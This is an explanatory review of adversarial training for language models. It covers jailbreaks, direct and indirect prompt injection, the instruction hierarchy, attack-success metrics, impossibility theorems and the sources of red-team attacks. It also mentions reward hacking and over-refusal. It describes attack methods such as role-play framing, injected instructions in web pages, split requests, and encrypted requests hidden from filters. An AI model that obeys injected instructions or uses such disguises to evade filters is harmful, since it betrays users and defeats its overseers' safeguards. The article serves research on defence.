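# Adversarial training and reinforcement learning for language model robustness: can more data and compute cover the space of attacks?

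## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the idea of adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine learning model resist attack. Developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, train it to behave correctly on them, and search again. Computer vision researchers developed the method in the 2010s for programs that label images. AI companies now apply it to large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and agents that act through tools such as a browser or an email account. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI trained one model to attack others, using as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs.

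### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer trains a model never to reveal the endings of novels. The model refuses when a user asks directly for the murderer's name, but reveals it when the same user asks it to play a librarian reading the last page aloud to a friend.

*SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes jailbreaks formally. The attacker starts with a request P that the model refuses, applies a transformation T, such as a role-play frame or a translation, and submits T(P). A judge, now usually another language model, compares the response with the original P and returns true or false. The judge is not given T(P), because the transformation may have disguised the request too thoroughly for a fair comparison.

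Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an instruction it should not obey. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that this is possible because a language model receives both its instructions and the data it is working on as text, with no separate channel for each.

In a direct injection, the user writes the injected text. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe an application that lists the main verbs in whatever a user submits. One user submits text saying that the model is now a greeting bot and must reply only with a greeting. The model should list the verbs in that text. If it greets the user instead, the injection has worked.

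In an indirect injection, the attacker's instructions are in a web page, email, file or tool output. For example, a user asks an assistant for last night's basketball score, one of the pages it opens contains a polite request to include a link to a certain website, and the assistant includes the link in its answer. The user is innocent and may well be the victim. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from injections by who is harmed. Jailbreaks usually produce content that is harmful to the public, while injections harm particular users by leaking their private data or deleting their files.

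### The instruction hierarchy

Operating systems guard against this problem by separating privileged code from ordinary code, and a well-built database does not execute what a visitor types into a form. Wallace and colleagues compared the language models of 2024 to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges, and proposed ranking instructions by source. OpenAI's current version ranks system messages from the company highest, followed by messages from the application developer, messages from the user, and tool output. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse.

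In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) turn the ranking into a procedure. It starts with all possible responses and keeps only those that satisfy the highest-ranked message, then does the same for each lower-ranked message in turn, skipping any instruction that would leave no responses. A user can therefore get an answer in Spanish, since many Spanish answers leave out the PIN, but can't get the PIN itself, because the higher-ranked instruction has already ruled out every response that reveals it.

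OpenAI (2025) adds further levels in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Fixed "root" rules rank above even system messages. Guidelines are at the other end, and a user can override them through context alone. For example, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model should generally comply when a user asks to be roasted, despite a default policy against abuse. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default, though a higher-ranking instruction can give them some.

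The instruction hierarchy suits prompt injection better than jailbreaks, because a jailbreak often contradicts no other instruction in the conversation. Guo and colleagues apply the hierarchy to jailbreaks by writing a safety policy into the system message, so that a harmful request conflicts with an explicit instruction.

Developers usually train models to follow the ranking, but models do not always follow it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that give too much weight to a lower-ranking request. Teaching the model to ignore everything below the system message would not solve the problem, because some of those requests are legitimate. A car-salesman bot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it should decline if the same customer asks it to become a gardening adviser. Refusing the Spanish request as well would be over-refusal, which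 means failing legitimate tasks because they resemble attacks.

### Threat models and success rates

A claim that a model resists attack means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker controls and knows, what resources they have, and what counts as success. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Attackers differ most in their knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and can calculate how any change to the input would alter the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, sometimes with the probabilities the model gave to each word.

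In the threat model for GPT-Red, the attacker may rewrite a single tool response, such as one search result, or a small number of unprivileged files. The user's own configuration files are off limits. The attacker typically sees the user's latest message and the text it is replacing, and it may query its target a limited number of times. An attack might succeed by leaking simulated private data or running a destructive command, but it earns no reward if it breaks the rules.

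*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) assumes a much weaker attacker, who sends one prompt and receives one reply. It excludes longer conversations and tool-using agents, so a good score on it is no evidence about how well an assistant that reads email resists attacks.

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, and it depends heavily on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. Suppose an attacker tries ten texts in each of ten scenarios and gets exactly one success in five of the scenarios. The rate is 5% per attempt but 50% per scenario after ten attempts. In the GPT-Red work, Wallace and colleagues count a scenario as lost if at least one attack succeeds within a given number of queries. Maple and colleagues count single responses, each to one prompt. Across eight models with public weights, they found that the share of unsafe responses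 rose from 11.08% on plain harmful requests to 18.65% when they applied eleven known jailbreak techniques to the same requests.

Contrary to that average, three of the larger models gave *fewer* unsafe responses under attack. They may be robust, may have failed to understand the transformed requests, or may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, regardless of its content. Errors by the automated judges may also have contributed, since they tended to label safe responses unsafe. Maple and colleagues recommend reading such scores alongside a measure of capability, because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Xu and colleagues also criticize success rates, because two attacks with the same score may exploit quite different weaknesses, and one of them may not work on a second run.

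The MLCommons attacks are static, meaning they come from a fixed list that does not depend on the defence being tested. The organisers keep the list secret so that developers cannot train on it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker searches for inputs that get past the particular defence. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) presents a filter that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. The paper distinguishes attackers who are unaware of the filter, those who know that some filter exists, and those who know its exact rule and can optimise against it. Its experiments use fixed attacks, and it claims no robustness against attackers who know the rule.

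The two sorts of test can give very different results. Nasr and colleagues examined two defences against prompt injection that rely on wording alone. One marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, succeeded as little as 1% of the time. When the researchers ran an automated search against each defence, the success rate passed 95% for both. Some of the difference arises because the search could try and revise many texts per scenario, whereas static attacks are fixed, but a real attacker can also keep trying.

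### Three ways to train a model

A language model uses its weights to calculate, from the text so far, a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, then adjust its behaviour with methods they also use to teach it to resist attacks. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) cites work that has taught the instruction hierarchy with each of the three methods below.

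Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with the responses the model ought to give. The developer adjusts the weights to make each response more probable, token by token. To get the right responses for many of their injection examples, Wallace and colleagues took the answer the model would have given without the injected text, then trained it to give the same answer with the text present. The weakness of demonstrations is that the model learns from a fixed set of responses that never includes its own mistakes.

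In preference optimisation, each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, and the update raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses a frozen copy of the model as a reference to keep the trained model from drifting too far. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* builds its pairs without human judgement. It takes two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a short Python program for each, which yields one response that obeys the higher-ranking instruction and one that obeys the lower.

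In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a reward function scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires a way to recognise a good response, but nobody has to write the ideal one. Guo and colleagues, for instance, sample several responses to each attack and use a Python program to run checks such as whether a secret PIN appears in them. They also class DPO as an offline form of reinforcement learning, so the boundary between these methods is loose. A familiar danger is reward hacking, in which the model finds a shortcut to a high score. A model that refuses every message containing the word "password", for example, would score well on password attacks. To guard against this, Guo and colleagues include harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden and count a refusal of these as a failure.

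A developer can run any of these methods on a fixed set of old attacks, but adversarial training in its original form requires searching for new attacks against the model as it changes.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the average error with the average *worst* error:

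min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, x is the input, perhaps a photograph of a cat, and y is the correct output, the label "cat". The attacker adds a change δ, chosen from a set S of allowed changes. θ stands for the model's weights, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output on x + δ gets further from y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that gives the highest loss while the weights stay fixed. E is the average of that highest loss over the data. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding the weights that make this average as small as possible.

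In practice, training alternates between the two problems. The training program takes a batch of examples, searches for a damaging δ for each, and updates the weights as if x + δ were an ordinary training example with label y. It has to search again for each new batch because the update may have made the old attacks less effective and others possible. Danskin's theorem shows that updating the weights at the worst δ reduces the worst-case loss when the function is smooth enough. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments in which the loss still went down.

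If the maximum loss over S is small, the loss is small for every δ in S, so no allowed attack succeeds. Such a guarantee is rare in this field, and it depends on the search coming close to the true maximum and on S containing the attacks that matter.

### What happened with image classifiers

Both conditions have their history in computer vision. By 2014 researchers knew that tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, could make a classifier mislabel it, but finding such changes was too slow for use in training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a shortcut. They computed in which direction each pixel should move to increase the loss, and moved every pixel by the same small amount ε in its own bad direction:

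δ = ε · sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

One step was enough to produce an adversarial example. The proposed explanation was that a network behaves almost linearly, so thousands of imperceptible changes to the input, all shifting the output in the same direction, add up to a large change.

Because these attacks took so little compute, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new ones against the current model throughout training. They gave clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still got at least 86.2% of the attacked images wrong, so the improvement came from searching for harmful changes. But the 17.9% was measured with the same one-step attack used in training, so it doesn't show how the network would fare against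 a better search.

Mądry and colleagues trained networks against projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps, moves the image back into the allowed set S whenever a step takes it outside, and can restart from random points. S contained every version of the image in which no pixel changed by more than ε. Networks trained on one-step attacks with a large ε overfitted to a narrow range of changes and had no resistance to the multi-step attack, while those trained on the multi-step attack were much more robust. On MNIST, with ε at 0.3 of the range from black to white, the best network correctly labelled 89.3% of the images under the hardest attack in the test suite, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts.

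CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, was harder. When the attacker could shift each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, accuracy under attack was 45.8%. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on untouched images, from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3%.

Mądry and colleagues tested how close the search came to the true maximum by restarting it 100,000 times on individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which is good evidence, though not proof, that gradient methods could not find a much worse attack. The network learned to withstand attacks within the ε used in training, but on MNIST its accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker could exceed that limit by a little.

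Later work suggests that the exact strength of the search mattered less than it had seemed. Wong and Rice (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that one-step attacks could train a network as well as multi-step ones, with far less compute, if each attack began from a random point. They still generated the attacks during training, against the network's current weights. Nasr and colleagues conclude from the whole record that training on precomputed or weak attacks failed as soon as attackers adapted, and that only a search inside the training loop gave meaningful robustness to the kinds of attack it covered.

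### Language has no box

Researchers have not agreed on what S should be for text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the difficulty by considering which attacks on image classifiers matter. If someone replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is correct. An attack must leave the picture looking the same, and a limit on pixel changes only roughly captures that requirement. Withstanding such changes was necessary for security, though never sufficient, and it gave researchers a common measure of robustness.

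Any text could be a jailbreak, because the developer wants the model never to produce the harmful response, whatever the input. The attacker might try a role-play, an appeal to sympathy, a string of gibberish or a document hundreds of pages long. The expression x + δ no longer applies, since the attacker can write the whole input instead of slightly changing an existing one.

The loss is also unclear. Harm has no formal definition, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points to a lack of consensus on how models should behave. Even the broadest rule, that any input leading to harmful output is a valid attack, is flawed because it includes the trivial case in which a user types something harmful and asks the model to repeat it.

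Developers can repair part of this by choosing narrower tasks. A few lines of code can check whether a PIN appears in a response, so the loss can be exact. For prompt injection, the GPT-Red threat model confines the attacker to one place in the input and sometimes limits the length and format of the text, but the attacker can still write almost anything there. A developer can still run the inner search, using an attacker model (a language model prompted or trained to write attacks) in place of the gradients used for images, and train on whatever it finds. But a low loss on those attacks no longer implies a low loss on the rest, so developers need another way to establish coverage, the share of successful attacks that the trained model has come to resist, including attacks it wasn't trained on.

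## How large the space of attacks is, and what has been proved about it

A developer could establish coverage beyond doubt by testing a model on every possible input, but there are far too many. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the attacker writes a text of 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. The attacker has 100,000 choices for each token, so the number of possible texts is

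100,000^100 = (10^5)^100 = 10^500

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, examined three real vocabularies of between 32,000 and 152,000 tokens. These allow between about 10^450 and 10^518 different texts of 100 tokens. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

Attacks can also be much longer than a hundred tokens. An attacker who sends ten messages of that length in one conversation has 10^5,000 possible combinations, not counting the model's replies. If the model accepts images, there are more than 10^7,000 possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels. An agent that opens web pages and files may read thousands of tokens of an attacker's text in one tool output. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, points out that the largest context windows (the amount of text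 a model can take in at once) hold about a library shelf of text, and that the Earth lacks the resources to test every string that fits.

Most of these strings are gibberish, but the number of sensible ones is still enormous. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^100 texts of 100 tokens.

### Why the count settles nothing

There are just as many harmless inputs, and models handle most of them well. For example, there are about 10^40 pairs of 20-digit numbers, and a model that has learned to add can get nearly all of their sums right, although its training included almost none of them.

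Adversarial training has worked against spaces of more than 10^500 possible attacks. In the MNIST experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the limit on pixel changes let an attacker set each of an image's 784 pixels to at least 77 of the 256 shades of grey, which gives more than 10^1,400 versions of every digit. Training used a minute fraction of these, yet the best network labelled most of the attacked images correctly. This was possible because all the versions of a digit look alike, so a network that handles some of them correctly has a good chance with the rest. For attacks written in language, the number of possible attacks matters much less than whether they resemble each other in a similar way.

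"Covering the space" can mean listing the attacks, sampling from every attack family, or getting the model to learn a rule that holds on attacks it has never seen. The size of the space makes each of these harder, but to different degrees.

### Listing the attacks

No finite list of attacks can be complete. Vassilev proves this by taking the longest attack on a supposedly complete list and putting a harmless request in front of it, with an instruction to ignore that request. The model ignores the request and processes the rest, so the result is an attack longer than any on the list. The proof assumes inputs of unlimited length. Real inputs are limited, but the limit is too high to matter in practice.

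The best argument for keeping a list of known attacks is that attackers reuse and adapt texts that have worked before rather than drawing strings at random, so blocking those texts makes their work harder. Vassilev, whose general conclusion is pessimistic, still recommends searching for new attacks and updating the rules to cover them, because a text that got past the old rules may fail against the new ones. This is a good reason to keep a list, but the list doesn't cover the space of attacks. An attacker can paraphrase a blocked text with almost no effort, and the list won't help against the paraphrase unless the model has learned something more general from it.

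### Sampling every family

There are far fewer families than strings, which makes them easier to cover in training, but attackers can combine them. Thirty families, each present or absent, give more than a billion combinations. Attackers can also invent new families, which developers cannot sample until someone has thought of them. Vassilev's examples include metaphor, rare dialects, elaborate professional scenarios, extreme politeness and gradual escalation over a conversation, and he considers the number of ways to hide harmful intent effectively limitless.

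The strongest reply comes from learning theory. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) studied a learner that doesn't know which attacks are possible. It can only show its current predictor to an attacker, see which attacks succeed, and update. Developers do something similar when they attack their own models. The bound on the number of examples and attacks the learner needs depends on the Littlestone dimension of the predictors it chooses from, not on the number of possible attacks. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time and some predictor fits them all.

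The guarantee covers future attacks from the same attacker if that attacker does not adapt. The error rate may be much higher against a different attacker, or against the same one after it has studied the finished predictor. For these cases, Montasser and colleagues analyse a learner that keeps updating after release, and they bound the total number of attacks that can succeed against it.

For a language model, such a bound would be enormous. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has at most 2^(16 billion) possible settings. A learner that always follows the majority of the settings not yet ruled out eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most 16 billion mistakes. That limit is finite, which the raw count of attacks would not suggest, but no developer could tolerate 16 billion successful attacks. If training on samples of every family works in practice, it must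 be because real attacks are much more alike than in the worst case.

### Learning a rule

The most ambitious goal of training is for the model to learn a rule, such as that instructions in a tool output have no authority, and apply it however the attacker words the instruction. Pant and colleagues argue that training can't guarantee this. An attacker can write the same request in plain English, in another language, in an encoding such as base64, or with a meaningless string at the end. Training fixes the model's behaviour on a finite number of these versions, and nothing in a standard language model forces it to treat the rest the same way.

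The argument is valid, but it shows only that success on the training examples does not guarantee success elsewhere. It does not show that an attack exists. The same argument applies to addition, since a model that gets every training sum right is not guaranteed to get other sums right.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) had earlier proved a more encouraging theorem, in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, about predictors that give one of two labels. The VC dimension of a class of predictors is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of labels. Researchers already knew that ordinary learning from examples is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The 2019 theorem is that a finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning against any set of attacks, even an infinite one. If each input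 has k attacked versions, the number of training examples has to grow only roughly as the logarithm of k, so going from 10^500 attacks to 10^1,000 would about double it.

The number of examples the theorem requires can be exponential in the VC dimension, which is far too many for a large network unless its data are far from the worst case. The learner must also be free to produce a predictor outside the original class, for example by taking a vote among several predictors. Montasser and colleagues constructed a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 for which every learner confined to the class fails, however many examples it sees. Minimising the worst-case loss over a network's weights, as the min-max objective does, is confined in this way, so there is no general guarantee that robustness on the training data will carry over to new data.

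A more specific result concerns one family of attacks on language models, in which the attacker appends a long adversarial suffix to a request. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) analyses a simplified transformer and finds that its bound on the error under attack depends on

√M_test / M_train

where M_train and M_test are the suffix lengths in training and in the attack. To keep the bound at the same order against suffixes of length 400, it is enough to train on suffixes of length about 20. There are vastly more long suffixes than short ones, so within this model training covers attacks far outside its own sample. But they all belong to one family, and the theorem has nothing to say about whether resistance to suffixes would help against a role-play.

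### Why language is harder than images

All of these theorems assume a definition of which inputs count as attacks and which output is correct. For language, there is no agreed set of allowed attacks and no formal definition of harm. Rando and colleagues published their argument at a 2026 conference as *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The version they first circulated in 2025 had a title describing such problems as getting harder to solve and evaluate.

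One of their reasons is that people use a language model for almost anything, whereas an image classifier has a single task. Developers therefore have to secure the model without being able to list everything it should do. This makes the usefulness a defence destroys nearly as hard to measure as the harm it prevents.

Searching for attacks is also harder for text than for images. Gradients are a less useful guide, because a small step along the gradient usually leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any token. The attacker also needs a numerical goal. Researchers have often used a proxy, such as the probability that the model's reply begins with words of agreement, but even then the search was slow and little better than random. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. Their evidence dates from 2024, before OpenAI trained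 GPT-Red, and the gap may have closed since. Even if it has, a search that finds no attack is much weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images, where restarted searches repeatedly reached similar losses.

Judging whether attacks succeeded adds more errors. Many automated judges have counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even when the content was harmless. Conversely, a developer who filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that both the filter and the judge miss.

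Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on images. An image classifier must answer "cat" for some pictures and not for others, whereas a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into several innocent ones and combine the answers, so that no single reply is one the model should have withheld.

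Rando and colleagues' objections apply less to prompt injection, where a program can often check whether an attack has worked. They recommend studying narrower problems like this one, including artificial ones such as jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix. They accept that newer models are harder to attack on average, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case.

### Robustness can require more examples

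In some settings, researchers can calculate how much data robustness requires. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked whether enough examples to make a classifier accurate are also enough to make it robust, and built a simple case where they could work out the answer. Each example is a list of d numbers with a label of +1 or −1. The positive class is centred on an unknown vector θ, whose entries are typically around 1 in size, and the negative class on −θ. Each example is its class's centre plus random noise with a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4).

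When d is large, the noise swamps each individual number. A classifier can still add up the weak evidence from all d of them, and the noise then largely cancels out. A single labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy. Now let an attacker shift each number by up to ε, where ε is a small constant. Leaving aside constants and a logarithmic factor, the learner now needs

n ≈ ε²√d

examples. If the inputs have 100 times as many numbers, it needs ten times as many examples.

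The proof starts from the best estimate of the two centres after n examples, which is some vector z for the positive class and −z for the negative. With few examples, every entry of z is within ε of zero, so the attacker can subtract z from each positive example and add it to each negative one. Given only what the n examples reveal, the two classes then have identical distributions, and no classifier can expect to do better than a coin toss. With more examples, the entries of z grow towards those of θ, until the necessary shift exceeds the attacker's limit.

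The theorem holds however the learner works and however much computing power it has, so a dataset good enough for accuracy can still be inadequate for robustness, no matter how hard one trains on it. Schmidt and colleagues saw signs of the same gap in real networks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training produced a network that withstood attacks on all its training images but only 47% of the test images, although it labelled about 87% of the unaltered test images correctly. On a dataset of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off long before accuracy under attack did.

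But a developer can meet the √d requirement by collecting more data, and some kinds of data require no extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed examples in which every number is either +1 or −1. If the attacker can shift each number by less than 1, the classifier can undo the attack by rounding to the nearer value, and a single example is again enough. When they built a similar rounding step into networks, it helped on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

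Rounding would probably work against some attacks on language models but not others. Decoding base64 or replacing look-alike characters with ordinary letters is a kind of rounding, and it could eliminate some families of attacks with little compute. A persuasive role-play has no standard form that a program could round it to.

### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked what happens if training makes bad behaviour very rare without removing it. They describe the model's probability distribution over texts, P, as a mixture:

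P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model receives a prompt. The components are like two authors, and the model almost never imitates the badly behaved one.

A prompt changes the weights. If the prompt reads like the work of the bad author, the model's continuation will lean towards that author too. Suppose that each sentence drawn from P₋ is, on average, e^β times as probable under P₋ as under P₊. After n such sentences, the odds in favour of the bad component have grown from about α to about α·e^(βn). The growth is exponential, so even a tiny α doesn't hold out for long. The theorem states that a prompt of

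n = (1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/η + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's expected behaviour, on a scale from −1 to +1, within η of the bad component's level.

Wolf and colleagues estimated from Llama models that log 1/α is plausibly between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With the values that most favour the defender, 30 and 5, the bad component has an initial weight of about one in ten trillion. Even so, a prompt of seven or eight sentences is enough to overcome that low weight when η is 0.01. Training that made the behaviour another million times rarer would lengthen the required prompt by fewer than three sentences.

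Further theorems show that some common precautions force the attacker to write a longer prompt but do not make the attack impossible. If a system message encourages good behaviour, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of that message. In a conversation, the attacker has to write more to outweigh the model's own well-behaved replies. If the developer samples several responses and shows only the best, the necessary length grows with the logarithm of the number of samples.

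To test the mechanism, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable, sampled sentences from it, and used them as prompts for the original chat model. The chat model's behaviour shifted towards the copy's after about three sentences, close to what the fitted formula predicted, and a system message delayed the shift by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was five times as large in the chat model as in the version without safety training. They therefore conjectured that training on human preferences makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. However, disagreeableness is very different from help with a weapon, and the fine-tuned copy is only a stand-in for a component that nobody knows how to extract.

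The theorem applies only if the model contains a bad component that keeps behaving badly after *every* prompt, and if each further sentence keeps distinguishing that component from the good one. It is often summarised as saying that a prompt can draw out any behaviour with a non-zero probability, but that condition is much weaker. Every language model meets it, because the usual calculation gives every possible text at least a minute probability. If a model continues to refuse no matter how much bad text comes before the request, then by the theorem's own logic it contains no such component. The theorem therefore shows that making the bad component rare is not enough, but it leaves open whether adversarial training can remove the component altogether. *Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a different statistical model, finding that jailbreaks are unpreventable if alignment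 fails to concentrate the model's outputs on safe responses.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

A developer can block dangerous prompts by putting a smaller model that needs less compute in front of the main model, instead of changing the main model itself. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can work. The proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, has no access to the model's weights, and must let nearly all innocent prompts through.

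In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request inside an innocent text. Anyone who writes a letter makes arbitrary choices, such as whether to open with "Hi" or "Hello", and a text generator makes them at random. The attacker encrypts the request and uses the encrypted bits to make these choices. Since those bits look random, the letter is statistically like any other. The large model can recover the bits from the words, but the filter can too, so the attacker also needs a key that only the large model can obtain.

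For this the attacker uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a fixed amount of time however many processors work on it. The version in the proof is

r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring the number r again and again, t times in all, and keeping only the remainder after division by n. The attacker makes n by multiplying two large primes, and knowing the primes gives a shortcut to the answer. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the t squarings one after another. The attacker picks a t that the large model has time for and the filter doesn't. The model solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. To the filter, the letter is indistinguishable from an innocent one.

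Other versions of the theorem cover stronger filters. A filter can have far more time than the model and still fail if the model and the attacker share a secret key. A filter on the model's outputs can fail when it is too hard to judge whether an output is harmful. Some filters that rewrite prompts can also fail if text can be watermarked in a way that survives the rewriting.

Ordinary language models don't solve time-lock puzzles hidden in letters, and Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones before, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. A milder form of the problem arises without cryptography whenever a large model can understand a disguised prompt that a small filter can't, because an attacker can use the disguise to get the prompt past the filter.

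The theorem rules out a filter that could protect any model without being as powerful as the model or looking inside it. It doesn't apply to adversarial training. The model in the proof decrypts the harmful request and then obeys it, and the attack would fail if the model refused after decrypting it. If anything, the theorem supports training the model itself rather than relying on something outside it.

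### Newer impossibility theorems

Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 are broader. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers wrappers, programs that rewrite prompts before the model receives them. It proves that no wrapper can do all three of these at once: be continuous (give similar prompts similar rewrites), leave all safe prompts unchanged, and make every output safe. In the argument, each prompt has a danger score and is safe if the score is below a threshold. A series of safe prompts can approach a prompt that is exactly on the threshold and therefore not safe. The wrapper leaves each safe prompt unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave the unsafe one unchanged.

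The proof checker Lean has verified the mathematics, so the only doubt is how well the theorem fits real systems. A prompt exactly on the threshold is not a serious failure, and to show that a whole region stays unsafe, the theorem must also assume that danger rises faster than the wrapper can reduce it. Text also changes in discrete steps, and for a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove only that a wrapper that makes everything safe must turn some different prompts into the same one. That is not a problem for a developer who replaces every attack with a single harmless message. The theorem explicitly excludes hard classifiers, systems that reject prompts, and safety training.

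Vassilev, who works at NIST, goes further and concludes that any set of guardrails will let some prompts through. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that a fixed set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth. But the truth his guardrails can't prove is about the length of the shortest program that could print a given prompt, which has no clear bearing on whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail would block it. His conclusion is also false for a guardrail that blocks every prompt. A convincing theorem would have to require that the system remain useful, as Ball and colleagues and Bhatt and colleagues both do.

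Pant and colleagues build on their point about finite training to argue that no defence inside a standard language model can prevent prompt injection perfectly. A standard model turns each token into the same list of numbers whether it comes from the developer or from an attacker. In the vocabularies they examined, between 61.5% and 82.3% of the tokens that appeared in system prompts also appeared in users' messages. The model therefore can't always tell from these numbers alone who wrote what. They assume that some overlap remains in the later layers, where the surrounding text affects the numbers. They also make a mistake in the last step of the proof, where they conclude that the model fails because its behaviour isn't guaranteed. When they tried five injection techniques on two small open models, both models refused every time, though the injected text changed the length and wording of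 their replies.

They suggest changing the architecture, for example by marking each token's origin in a way an attacker can't forge, or by letting a separate program decide which tools the model may use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an unsolved research problem, and doubts that separating them would be enough. An agent that never follows an outsider's instructions may still act on the outsider's false data, for example by copying a wrong account number into a payment.

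*RAPO* (2026) analyses how much reasoning a model must do before it recognises an attack. In its idealised setting, a prompt mixes one harmful idea with k harmless ones, and the model examines the ideas in its written reasoning before deciding whether to refuse. The paper proves that the amount of safety reasoning must grow at least in proportion to k, so an attacker who doubles the number of harmless ideas can double the minimum reasoning the defender needs. If the required reasoning grew only in proportion to k, a defender could still meet the requirement.

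## Generating the attacks to train on

How much a model learns from a limited sample of attacks depends on which attacks it contains. Developers get attacks from four main sources: people, language models prompted to write them, gradient search over tokens, and attacker models trained by reinforcement learning. Each source produces attacks that the others tend to miss.

### Human red-teamers

Red-teamers are people who attack a system at its developer's request. They start with a goal, such as getting an assistant to leak a file, then write a prompt by hand and revise it after each reply. This produces readable attacks in fairly small numbers. In the GPT-Red work, Wallace and colleagues warn that a model can quickly overfit to the attack patterns in such small datasets.

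*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes human red-teaming as expensive and dependent on individual creativity. People rarely find the unnatural strings that gradient search produces, but they were the first to spread a request over several messages, put it in the past tense, or split it into harmless-looking pieces. These strategies work on many models, and automated methods did not produce them on their own. People also reuse tricks they learned on one goal when they move to the next. Human red-teamers are therefore more useful for discovering new attack families than for filling a training set.

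### Prompted attacker models

The instructions for a prompted attacker model describe the task, the goal and usually some known strategies. The model writes an attack, reads the target's reply and a judge's score, and tries again. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker writes several revisions of each attempt, and the program drops the branches that the judge scores lowest. Evolutionary search keeps a population of attacks and has a language model rewrite the promising ones.

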